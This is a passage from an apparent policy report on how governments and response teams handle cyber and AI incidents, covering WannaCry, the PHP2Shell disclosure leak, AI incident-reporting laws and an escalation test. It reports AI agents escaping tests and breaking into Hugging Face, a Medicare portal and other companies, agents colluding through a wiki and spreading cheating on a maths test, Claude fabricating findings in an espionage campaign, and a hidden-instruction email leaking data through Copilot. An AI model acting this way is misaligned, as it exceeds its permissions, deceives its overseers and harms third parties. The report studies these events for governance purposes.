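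The directory's best-documented uses are a simulation exercise and tests in which UN officials message the contacts to check that they reply. There is little public evidence that states have relied on it during a major attack. CSIRTs that already know each other do not need it, and governments may not publicise exchanges they consider sensitive.

### WannaCry: a fix that many had not installed

On 12 May 2017 a malicious program called WannaCry began locking the files on Windows computers and demanding a ransom in bitcoin. It spread through a flaw in Windows file sharing, without anyone having to click on anything. Within a day it had infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries, according to *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a study from the British policy institute Chatham House (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026). The study puts the cost to the National Health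 Service (NHS) at £92 million and the worldwide cost at about $8 billion.

The attack disrupted at least a third of the NHS trusts in England, which run the country's hospitals. Ambulances had to divert and doctors could not open patients' records. Some trusts switched off their own systems as a precaution because central advice had not arrived in time. Private security companies led the early technical response together with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which the British government had set up months before. Wilkinson and colleagues describe the information sharing as fairly informal but quick and effective. In Europe, the CSIRTs Network coordinated its response to a live attack for the first time.

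Marcus Hutchins, a 22-year-old British researcher working outside these bodies, stopped the spread. He noticed that the program tried to contact a long, meaningless web address before it attacked a computer. Nobody owned the address, so he registered it for about ten dollars, hoping to count the infections. He learned afterwards that the program shut itself down whenever it got a response from the address. Hutchins needed no government's permission, and registering the address protected computers in every country at once. He was also lucky, because the attackers could easily have left that check out.

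The main failure came before the attack. Microsoft had published a fix two months earlier, in March, and the NHS's technology agency had told trusts to install it. The National Audit Office, which examines British public spending, later found that the health department had no formal way to check whether trusts had followed such advice. Stopping the worm also didn't repair the damage, and most of the £92 million went on restoring data and systems in the following weeks. Machines without the fix remained vulnerable to new versions of the worm, one of which halted production at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC in August 2018.

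### The PHP flaws of October 2026: a secret that leaked

Roughly 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. In *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, Daubois (2026), a member of the team, explains that PHP's security depends on a small group of volunteers and paid developers with limited time. In October 2026, the group was about to fix two flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider take control of a web server without a password.

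One of the developers had seen the first signs of trouble in 2024. The team drafted several fixes, but each had a drawback, such as breaking other programs that depend on PHP. The team made decisions by consensus and could not agree. Since nobody knew of a practical way to exploit the flaw, work on it stopped and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation, a non-profit that pays some of the developers, calls the delay "a structural failure" in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026).

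AI changed the situation on 11 August 2026, when the security firm Calif showed that an attack was possible. Calif had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model to help find it, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Flaws Prompt Precautionary Shutdowns Across European Public Services* (2026). OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. The foundation made the repair its top priority, and everyone involved agreed to keep quiet until a release on 22 October.

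The flaws stayed secret for ten weeks. On the afternoon of 20 October, a user of the forum Hacker News posted their CVE numbers, according to Poireault (2026) in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*. The user later said they had not known about the restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. The post gave no technical details and listed the severity score as 10.0 instead of 9.2. Constantin (2026) reports in *A structural failure* that a few hours after the post, Calif published a video of its attack by mistake and deleted it, but copies had already spread.

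The foundation brought the release forward by a day. It could not publish at once because the companies that distribute PHP were still packaging the fix, and many users would have had no easy way to install it. One of these companies, Chainguard, released its own version early on 21 October without waiting for the others. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) quotes a statement in which the foundation complained that any attacker could now study the fix to work out the flaw while everyone else was still waiting.

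Chainguard's chief executive replied that reports of attacks had justified the early release. Barnes (2026) rejects those reports in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*. But Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, three days before the leak, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). If Amazon is right, someone outside the agreement may already have known about the problem, and waiting was riskier than the foundation believed.

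National and European teams spread the warning quickly, though they could do little about the flaws themselves. CERT-EU's *Critical Vulnerabilities in PHP* (2026) went out on the evening of 20 October, before any fix existed. It advised organisations to find out which of their systems used PHP, prepare to update them and consider disconnecting any they could not update. The British NCSC gave similar advice, and Spain's national team, INCIBE-CERT, published its own alert, *Múltiples vulnerabilidades en PHP* (2026). ENISA, the CSIRTs Network and other European bodies issued a joint statement.

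The fix came out at 13:40 UTC on 21 October. By then the Dutch government had taken several sites offline, including DigiD, which people use to log in to public services. The European Patent Office and Finnish agencies also restricted services. They acted because they feared attackers would use AI as the defenders had. One researcher warned that "exploitation may happen instantly, on a large scale" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Governments across Europe take sites offline over PHP security flaws*).

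Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports that attackers began trying the flaws on a large scale soon after the release. Yet Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, judges that by 30 October defenders had "largely averted" a wave of mass hacks. It is hard to know how much the shutdowns and the rush to update contributed. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the response was an overreaction. Taking a login service offline for a day is expensive, but the officials who decided to do so had no technical details and only hours to act.

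Many servers may stay vulnerable for years. The PHP project fixed only versions 8.2 and later, and the security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive a fix, according to Greig.

### Where the model works and where it fails

In both cases the teams moved much faster than a system of formal notifications between governments could have. They warned the public within hours, without anyone first having to agree on whether the event met an international threshold. Many people could also act independently. One researcher stopped WannaCry, and thousands of website owners updated PHP themselves.

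That independence is also the main weakness. CSIRTs could not make hospitals install Microsoft's fix, and the PHP team could not stop Chainguard from releasing early. The team could leave Chainguard out of the next confidential disclosure, but that would also delay protection for Chainguard's customers. European law helps a little, because NIS2 lets regulators give binding instructions to the organisations it covers and fine them up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These powers stop at the EU's borders, and they are more useful for improving security over several years than for getting a server switched off within an hour.

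The system also relies on people nobody is obliged to pay, such as the PHP team, whose work governments and large companies depend on. According to the PHP Foundation, the team has had to work through more than 100 invalid, duplicate or unrepeatable reports since July 2026, as AI makes it easier to search for flaws.

Coverage is thinner in poorer countries. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, counted 139 countries with a national response team in 2024, which leaves more than 50 without one. Even a country with a team can be overwhelmed. Costa Rica declared a national emergency in May 2022 after criminals attacked its finance ministry and other agencies, and it relied heavily on help from the United States, Spain and private companies. Such help depends on other governments and companies being willing to give it. If an attack hit forty countries at once, the poorest would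 have to compete with the others for the same experts.

Trust breaks down most seriously when governments are themselves the attackers. WannaCry used a hacking tool that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had built. The agency had kept the underlying flaw secret for its own spying, until a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the tool and published it. The United States and Britain later blamed the attack on North Korea. Hospitals that had no part in hiding or exploiting the flaw had to deal with the results.

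Laws can also conflict with coordinated disclosure. Since 2021 China has required software companies to report flaws to its industry ministry within two days, usually long before a fix is ready. In November 2021 an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a program used worldwide, and reported it to the volunteers who maintain it. The ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not informed it promptly. Foreign companies have reason to worry that the ministry will pass such reports to Chinese intelligence agencies.

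Attacks on Microsoft's SharePoint software in July 2025 raised a similar concern. The European Commission, ENISA, CERT-EU and the CSIRTs Network issued a joint warning on 22 July, according to CADE's *EU authorities issue joint warning on SharePoint vulnerabilities and urge immediate action*. The same day, Microsoft blamed groups linked to the Chinese state for some of the attacks. It later stopped giving certain Chinese companies advance examples of how to exploit flaws in its products. FIRST faced the same difficulty and suspended its Russian and Belarusian members in March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. These decisions are understandable, but each removes a channel that the remaining teams might need in an emergency.

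### Which AI incidents these teams can handle

CSIRTs can already deal with an AI incident that involves a break-in or an ordinary software flaw. The exposed database at Moltbook was a familiar mistake, and the remedy was to close it and replace the digital keys. In the espionage campaign that used Claude Code, national teams could help the victims find and remove the intruders. If someone stole a model's weights, a CSIRT could investigate the theft and help close the way in, but it could not get the copies back.

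The existing tools for handling software flaws also work for some weaknesses peculiar to AI. In 2025 researchers at the company Aim Security found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak a company's private data. They told Microsoft privately, Microsoft repaired the product, and the flaw received a CVE number like other software flaws.

A national team could reasonably conclude, however, that the pharmacy chatbot that recommends overdoses is outside its remit. NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. Nobody has broken into the chatbot's computers or altered its data, and the service is running normally. The severity scores would also be of little use, because they measure damage to computer systems and their data, not harm to people, such as a child's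 overdose.

The repair is also harder to check. An administrator can look up the version of PHP on a server and know whether it contains the fix for PHP2Shell. Retraining a chatbot may make the dangerous answer rarer without eliminating it, and the answer may still appear in another language or when a customer words the question differently. To check the repair, a CSIRT would need access to the model and specialists who can test it. Few national teams have either, but AI security institutes are more likely to have both.

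The same limits apply when a model deceives its users, encourages someone's delusions or pursues a goal that nobody gave it. There may be no intruder to remove or faulty line of code to replace. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, conclude that established cybersecurity practice alone cannot fully deal with the new threats. They asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank the field's needs, and better sharing of information about threats and incidents came second in importance. Some of the researchers work for companies that sell AI security services, as the study discloses, but this recommendation would benefit their competitors and governments just as much.

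Some researchers have proposed a separate network for AI modelled on FIRST. Until one exists, a national CSIRT could still be useful in the pharmacy case because its staff answer the phone at night and may well know someone on the developer's security team.

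## Who notices an AI incident first, and whom must they tell?

A response team can help only after someone tells it about a problem, and the first person able to report one often works for the developer. Several laws now require developers to report incidents, but most of these duties apply only after someone has been harmed, and developers often have no way of knowing when that has happened.

### Who can see what

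A developer that runs its own model can see which accounts use it, how often, and usually what they ask for. As in the pharmacy example, it can't see what people do with the answers, while deployers and victims see the harm but not the conversation that led to it. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) describe a class of incidents in which nobody can see both the warning sign and the harm.

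Some influence campaigns leave little trace at any one company. Russian operators have generated articles for fake news sites on their own copies of Meta's Llama models, so no developer had logs of the work. Other operators may split their requests among several companies' chatbots, so each company sees only a fragment. An intelligence agency already watching the operators, or a journalist who finds the same story on dozens of sites, has a better chance of recognising such a campaign.

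Outsiders can also notice incidents that developers have missed or not disclosed. In early September 2026 Reuters reported that thousands of AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks by themselves, had used a wiki as a message board to swap answers during a timed test. The agents were probably OpenAI's. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that within hours Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent German researcher, had set his own AI agent to search the web for the odd names and phrases the others had used. He belongs to Swarmchasers, a group that says it has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. The group had to infer from the agents' style whose they were, whereas OpenAI could have checked its own records.

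Detection asymmetry, as used here, means that whoever sees the warning sign first tends to have the least reason to report it. A developer that reports a fault may face lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. The people who would benefit from the warning are mostly strangers to the developer, and they can't ask for information they don't know exists. The asymmetry is weaker when an outsider is to blame, because the developer can then present itself as the one who caught the culprit.

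### How Anthropic noticed GTG-1002

The espionage campaign that used Claude Code is a case of that kind. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and named the group behind it GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into a handful of them.

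The persistence of the attackers' activity led to their detection. At its peak they made thousands of requests, several every second, which no human could have typed. Anthropic spent the next ten days working out how far the campaign reached. It banned accounts as it found them, told affected organisations "as appropriate" and shared its findings with the authorities. It told the public in November, about two months after the detection.

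Anthropic's report leaves out much that another government would want to know, such as which countries the targets were in, which authorities the company contacted and on which day. It is also unclear whether the organisations that fought off the attack received a warning. Almost everything known about the case comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that its monitoring worked.

The company also had a limited view of the campaign, because it could see only what the group did with Claude. It found signs that the group had handed its access to victims' networks to other teams. Banning the accounts would not have removed any such teams from those networks, so the warning mattered more than the ban to organisations already broken into. The logs were also an unreliable record of the damage, because Claude had exaggerated some findings and made up others, including passwords that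 didn't work.

Anthropic may have had no legal duty to tell anyone. California's law had not yet taken effect. The European Union's duty to report serious incidents had applied to the most powerful models since August 2025, but theft of documents doesn't clearly meet the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. NIS2 would have required victims in the European sectors it covers to report the break-ins, but some may have learned of them only when Anthropic told them.

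### What the law requires

According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026), only China, the EU, California and South Korea had adopted reporting duties specific to general-purpose AI as of November 2025. New York and Illinois will join them on 1 January 2027. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that no US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its AI has broken out of a test. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia pledged controls and audits in an accord with the White House, but the accord is not a law.

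The table sets out the main rules.

| Rule | Applies from | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Serious incident involving one of the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | August 2025 | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | As above |
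| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable public safety authority |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Essentially as in California | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Essentially as in California | 72 hours | State authorities |
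| China, generative AI measures | August 2023 | Illegal content | No fixed number of days | The competent authorities |
| China, cybersecurity incident rules | November 2025 | Relatively serious cybersecurity incidents and worse | 4 hours for most operators, 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Cyberspace authorities, or the sector's regulator and the police |

The AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice sets specific deadlines. A company that signs the code has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A developer that doesn't sign, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

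Article 73 separately requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices product safety (Latham & Watkins, *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, 2025). The reporting period starts once the provider knows of a potentially serious incident and has found at least a reasonable likelihood that its system caused it. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that the first report may be incomplete. The Act set the duty to start in August 2026, but the EU has since moved to postpone the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027.

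Companies complain that they can't tell what counts as serious. Another law firm, DLA Piper (2025), says many terms in the Act's definition are vague or undefined. Gomez and colleagues explain that infringements of fundamental rights are especially hard to detect, because a developer would have to list every relevant obligation in EU law, decide what breaks each one and work out what a breach would look like in its data. Tech Policy Press' *EU regulations are not ready for multiagent AI incidents* criticises the draft guidance on Article 73 for assuming that one AI system causes one incident. The wiki incident would be hard to report on that basis, since thousands of agents took part.

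California's definition is clearer but very narrow. A critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in property damage. A breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm, an example from Gomez and colleagues, would fall short of these thresholds. Even if no harm results, the definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. Fischer and Presta judged that, by the end of November 2026, none of the known cases of AI breaking out of a test had clearly met the definition.

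China has by far the shortest deadlines, but its rules address other problems. The 2023 measures cover content that Chinese law forbids and require providers to give users a way to complain. The cybersecurity rules cover damage to networks and data, and the pharmacy chatbot might fall outside both sets of rules.

None of these rules requires the recipient of a report to warn a government outside its own jurisdiction. In the EU, a national authority that receives an Article 73 report must immediately notify the European Commission. The Commission and the member states may exchange confidential information with foreign regulators with whom they have confidentiality agreements. California officials may pass reports to the federal government, but the law has no provision on sharing them with foreign governments. California could therefore receive a report about a model that is harming people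 in Brazil and not tell the Brazilian government.

### A theft of model weights

Suppose that on Monday 1 February 2027 a Californian developer discovers that an intruder has copied the weights of its best model. The developer has signed the EU's Code of Practice and sells the model in Europe. It doesn't know who the intruder is, and nobody seems to have used the copy yet.

| Time since discovery | Who must officially know |
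|---|---|
| 24 hours | Nobody, unless the theft creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| 72 hours | Nobody, because the New York and Illinois duties generally require harm |
| 5 days | The EU's AI Office, under the Code of Practice |
| 15 days | Nobody else, because California's duty also requires harm |

So after two weeks, an office in Brussels would know about a theft of model weights in California, while California's own emergency office might not. The developer would be reporting to Brussels under a voluntary code, which treats the theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach. The AI Act's four categories of serious incident generally require harm to have happened, so a developer that hadn't signed the code could argue that it had nothing to report.

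General business law might make the theft public sooner. A company listed in the United States must tell investors about a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, though the government can delay publication for national security reasons. In practice, most developers would also call the FBI on the first day to try to recover their property. But that call wouldn't warn Japan or Kenya, where the thief may be planning to use the model.

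Waiting for harm makes little sense in this case, because the developer can't watch a copy that runs on someone else's computers. If the thief used it to attack a hospital three weeks later, the hospital would see the attack without knowing which model was used. The developer might never connect the attack to the theft, and the 15-day period might never start.

Gomez and colleagues would require an alert as soon as the weights are stolen. They compare the theft with smallpox, which a country must report to the WHO even if there is only a single case. They argue that an alert before any harm is justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and the damage. The theft of a leading model's weights could well meet all three conditions. Such thefts should also be rare enough that automatic alerts wouldn't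 overwhelm the recipients, though they would have to keep each alert secret while investigators were still tracking the thief.

### The dispute over what companies must disclose

Since July 2026 the debate about reporting has centred on harm that developers' own models do during tests. That month it emerged that OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI notified the AI Office and published a technical report, but it disclosed less about other incidents.

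In September independent researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. The European Commission confirmed that it had received no formal incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm the researchers' allegation that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. The company had not reported the agents' use of the wiki either. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" rather narrowly.

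The Australian case is harder to defend. On 18 June one of OpenAI's research models entered a restricted portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports. That was 84 days after the breach and, by Fischer and Presta's account, a month after OpenAI discovered it. The company sent the notice to a general public inbox. It said it had found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

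Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, complained that OpenAI had taken too long, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). OpenAI apologised and accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. The Australian government may have caused part of the delay, because Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays on its side too. A national focal point for AI, with a telephone number that developers knew, would have removed any excuse for using the public inbox, but it would not have shortened the month's delay before that.

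Other developers have similar problems. Fischer and Presta report that Google's Gemini broke into three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it, and that Google told the public almost two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations, and Anthropic later published a detailed report on its incidents.

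The AI Office has now sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic because it judged the documents they had handed over voluntarily insufficient, according to a Euronews account cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission says its first requests cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these cases. It exempts research and testing carried out before a model goes on the market, and the breakouts happened during tests. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent inside another company's servers is operating in the real world. But that wording seems meant for planned trials, so it is a poor fit for an accidental escape. The Hugging Face breach may also not qualify as a "serious incident", since it killed nobody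 and disrupted no critical infrastructure. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta note that the guidance isn't binding.

A narrow reading of the law would exclude most of the incidents that have alarmed governments in 2026. A company whose model breaks into someone else's computers should have to tell the owner promptly, whatever the courts decide about the current wording. The owner needs to check for damage and may have no other way of learning what happened.

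### Why developers keep quiet

Legal exposure is the most obvious reason for a company to withhold details of an incident. On 3 August, within weeks of the news about Hugging Face, 15 US state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records and said that it might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws. Alabama issued a subpoena on 20 August and California followed on 30 September, according to Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*. These are reasonable responses to a serious breach, but another company's lawyers could conclude that a detailed public account gives prosecutors and plaintiffs a place to start.

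Companies may be even more cautious about reporting because the law on who is liable is unsettled. The main US statute on hacking requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authority. Fischer and Presta explain that if an agent acted by itself, prosecutors may struggle to show that any person had that intention. Such a company may escape punishment if it says little, but a full report could provide evidence that its staff had seen the risk and carried on.

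Concern about reputation can also discourage reporting, as it does for governments that fear travel bans after disclosing an outbreak. Delay can be justified, because an early report may be wrong or help other attackers.

Competition law discourages companies from warning each other. If several leading developers agreed to withhold a risky feature, a regulator might suspect them of dividing up the market. In 2015 the US Congress protected companies from antitrust claims over sharing signs of cyberattacks, but that protection may not cover a finding that chatbots encourage delusions.

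The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes several of the largest developers, carries some of these warnings. Its members exchange information about weaknesses in models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities, according to NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from a workshop at the US standards agency. The Forum takes no part in mandatory reporting. The slides advise governments not to let such exchanges accidentally trigger a duty to report, since companies might then stop sharing. That concern is fair, but the arrangement leaves a hospital or a foreign government dependent on what the members choose to pass on.

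Companies that report incidents already have some legal protection. The European Commission states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests. Neither is a full safe harbour (a promise not to punish a company for what it reports promptly and honestly). A regulator that receives a report can still open an investigation, as OpenAI found after telling the AI Office about Hugging Face.

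A broad safe harbour would go too far, because a company could escape responsibility for recklessness by confessing to it. A better rule would keep the underlying conduct punishable, but with reduced penalties for companies that report promptly and much higher ones for those that conceal incidents. This would only work if companies believed that someone might discover what they had concealed.

Employees are among the people most likely to reveal a concealed incident. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against staff who assess safety risks and report a catastrophic danger, and it requires large developers to give them a way to report anonymously within the company. The EU's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Such laws help most when the employee can show that the company broke a law, so narrow definitions of an incident also weaken these protections.

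### What nine other industries do

Wei and Heim looked for lessons in nine American industries where accidents can be deadly: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe any reporting system by seven choices its designers must make. The last column of the table applies their scheme to California's law.

| Choice | Options | SB 53 |
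|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning about safety, or holding companies to account | Some of each |
| Who reports to whom | Companies, employees, users, victims, third parties and governments | Developers and the public report to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety and security |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, exposure to the hazard, near miss or harm | Mostly harm |
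| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory for developers, voluntary for the public |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Reports exempt from public-records requests |
| What follows | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Officials may share reports, and publish anonymised summaries from 2027 |

Wei and Heim found that few systems try both to learn from incidents and to punish companies for them, because the two goals require conflicting designs. People report their own mistakes more freely to someone who can't fine them, but holding companies accountable requires a regulator with the power to investigate. Wei and Heim suggest that a government with both goals may need separate systems.

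In US aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates airlines, but NASA runs the confidential system to which pilots and others report errors and near misses. NASA has no power over airlines, and it removes reporters' names from the reports. The FAA generally waives penalties for a pilot who files a report within ten days of an unintentional violation, though accidents and crimes don't qualify. Companies still have to report accidents through other channels.

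An AI security institute could take NASA's role, since it has technical staff and usually no power to punish. Anonymity would be harder to copy. Thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft, but so few companies train the most advanced models that a description of an incident may identify the one responsible. The system would probably work better for individual engineers and for the many deployers than for the leading developers themselves.

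Harm from pesticides is scattered among farm workers and consumers, so reports come from doctors, laboratories, poison control centres and state agencies as well as manufacturers. Wei and Heim expect information about AI harms to be just as dispersed. They recommend several reporting channels for different groups, including one at each developer for its users, because some developers have no form for reporting harm. In the pharmacy example, such channels would give the poison centre and the pharmacists somewhere to report what they know.

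### A hotline for AI agents

In September 2026, two hotlines opened for AI agents to report suspected misbehaviour by other agents, according to Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026). Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, built one of them for agents that can open web pages but do little else online. The agent writes its message into the address of the page it requests, according to Сизов (2026), in *Агенти ШІ тепер можуть робити доноси один на одного*. The agents on the wiki had posted their messages in a similar way. The second hotline, agenthotline.ai, is for agents with full internet access, and humans can use it too.

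The idea has some experimental support. Сизов describes a Google DeepMind study in which researchers gave 100 agents mathematical problems. One agent found a loophole, the cheating spread, and within 27 minutes the group had "solved" 34 extremely hard problems. About a quarter of the agents checked the false proofs, warned others and complained to the organisers, and they eventually outnumbered the cheats by 24 to 14. Some used a tool meant for reporting software faults to alert the humans.

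An agent may notice an incident long before any person does, because it works alongside other agents and can read their messages. But agents make things up, as Claude did during the espionage campaign, and a stranger could flood a public hotline with false reports. An agent that misunderstood an ordinary task might also send a company's confidential data to an outsider. Developers could avoid such leaks by giving agents an internal channel to the staff who supervise them, but the developer would then again decide whether to tell anyone outside.

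## When should an AI incident be passed from national to international handling?

A government that learns of an AI incident has to decide whether to handle it alone or involve other countries. Waiting too long may let the harm spread until no one can stop it, but if the government raises the alarm over every fault, officials abroad will stop paying attention.

### Late warnings and false alarms

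Gomez and colleagues conclude that an incident's potential to spread can be a reason to escalate it before it has done much harm. They cite two cyberattacks that left very different amounts of time for a warning. In the SolarWinds espionage campaign, which came to light in 2020, a warning would have helped for months, because intruders stayed in a software company's systems for about fourteen months. Updates they had tampered with reached roughly 18,000 organisations. The NotPetya malware of 2017 struck so many companies at nearly the same moment that a call between governments would have come too late, and it caused more than $10 billion in damage.

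The case for alerting other countries early also draws on environmental economics. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when a decision might cause irreversible damage and nobody yet knows how much, keeping options open until better information arrives has value. Early warning keeps options open because a government can withdraw a false alarm the next day but can't recover the days it lost by staying silent.

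False alarms still do harm, and the best evidence on how often they happen comes from public health. In *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012) examined Annex 2, the four-question test for notifying the WHO. One investigator applied it to 175 past disease events, using only information available at the time. Three experts, who had not seen the investigator's answers, then judged with hindsight which events had been of international concern. The investigator would have reported 44 of the 46 events they picked, but also 80 of the other 129, almost two false alarms for every correct report.

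Edelstein and colleagues accept that ratio because missing a dangerous outbreak is much worse than a false alarm. They warn, however, that the ratio could become a problem if governments reported more events, and it could easily become one with AI. Suppose authorities assess 1,000 AI incidents a year and 20 of them need an international response. A test with the same error rates would catch 19 of the 20 and raise about 600 false alarms.

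Some officials worry about raising false alarms. *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations* (Anema, Druyts and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 133 national focal points. About 31% feared that contacting a neighbouring country early could needlessly alarm its government, and 28% feared that contacting the WHO early could attract needless media attention.

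### Eight criteria and three outcomes

Gomez and colleagues found no working test in AI law for when to pass an incident to international handling, so they designed one, published in April 2026 and revised in May. They drew on European and Californian AI rules and on sectors such as health, finance and nuclear power, and cut 27 candidate criteria down to eight. An assessor works through the criteria in order and reaches one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means mobilising an international response, "alert" means passing on information or offering help, and "discard" means taking no international action.

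| Step | Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did AI help cause the incident? | Continue | Discard |
| 2 | Is the AI system in scope? | Continue | Discard |
| 3 | Does an immediate trigger apply? | Escalate | Continue |
| 4 | Is the incident part of a wider pattern? | Assess the related incidents together | Assess it alone |
| 5 | Has the harm reached Level 4 or 5 in any category? | Escalate | Continue |
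| 6 | Does spread across borders call for international coordination? | Escalate, or alert in milder cases | Continue |
| 7 | Does irreversible harm have consequences for other countries? | Escalate | Continue |
| 8 | Did a near miss expose a serious danger to other systems? | Alert | Discard |

At the first step, assessors record how confident they are that AI played a part. If the evidence is weak or disputed, they keep the incident under review while they look for more. They don't have to establish whether anyone meant to cause harm, because that is rarely clear at the start and other countries may need a warning either way.

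Three events lead to escalation at once, even if nobody has yet come to harm:

- an AI system gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- someone steals the weights of a model that could significantly increase the risk of misuse, and nobody has confirmed that the theft is contained
- a developer can't confirm that it is able to correct or shut down a system or a network of agents

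If none of these applies, assessors look for related incidents, since many small harms with a common cause may add up to a serious one. Incidents that share a technical component, such as the same model or training data, count as one if they occur within about 30 days of each other. The limit is about 60 days for different systems that share a type of use or group of users, and about 90 days for different models that independently behave in the same harmful way.

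Financial firms in the EU already do something similar, checking every month for related computer failures over the previous six months. The shorter periods for AI may be a mistake, because investigators connected parts of one Russian influence campaign months or years after they happened. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that they have no way to reopen a period that has expired.

Assessors then rate the harm from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) in ten categories, ranging from physical injury to damage to democracy. In the April version, a rating of 4 or 5 in any one category leads to escalation, even if the harm stays within one country. A diagnostic system that killed several patients in one city would therefore trigger an international response even if no other country used it. Yet Gomez and colleagues also write that a severe incident is a domestic matter if one country can cope with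 it.

Governments adopted a treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents in 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. Under it, a state must report an accident if the radiation could affect another country, however mild the accident is at home.

The rule on cross-border spread is also too broad. Confirmed harm in two countries is enough for escalation, however slight, so a shopping chatbot that overcharged one customer in France and another in Belgium would qualify. A minimum of Level 3 would exclude most such cases without changing the outcome of any incident in the test described below. If the harm has reached only one country but is spreading towards others, assessors escalate when containment requires action abroad or the harm is irreversible, and otherwise send an alert.

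Even an incident that has stopped spreading can do permanent damage that affects other countries. Gomez and colleagues divide recovery into four layers, each of which depends on the one before:

1. stopping the harmful process
2. regaining control of the system
3. restoring its technical state, such as clean training data
4. restoring what society has lost, such as trust in institutions

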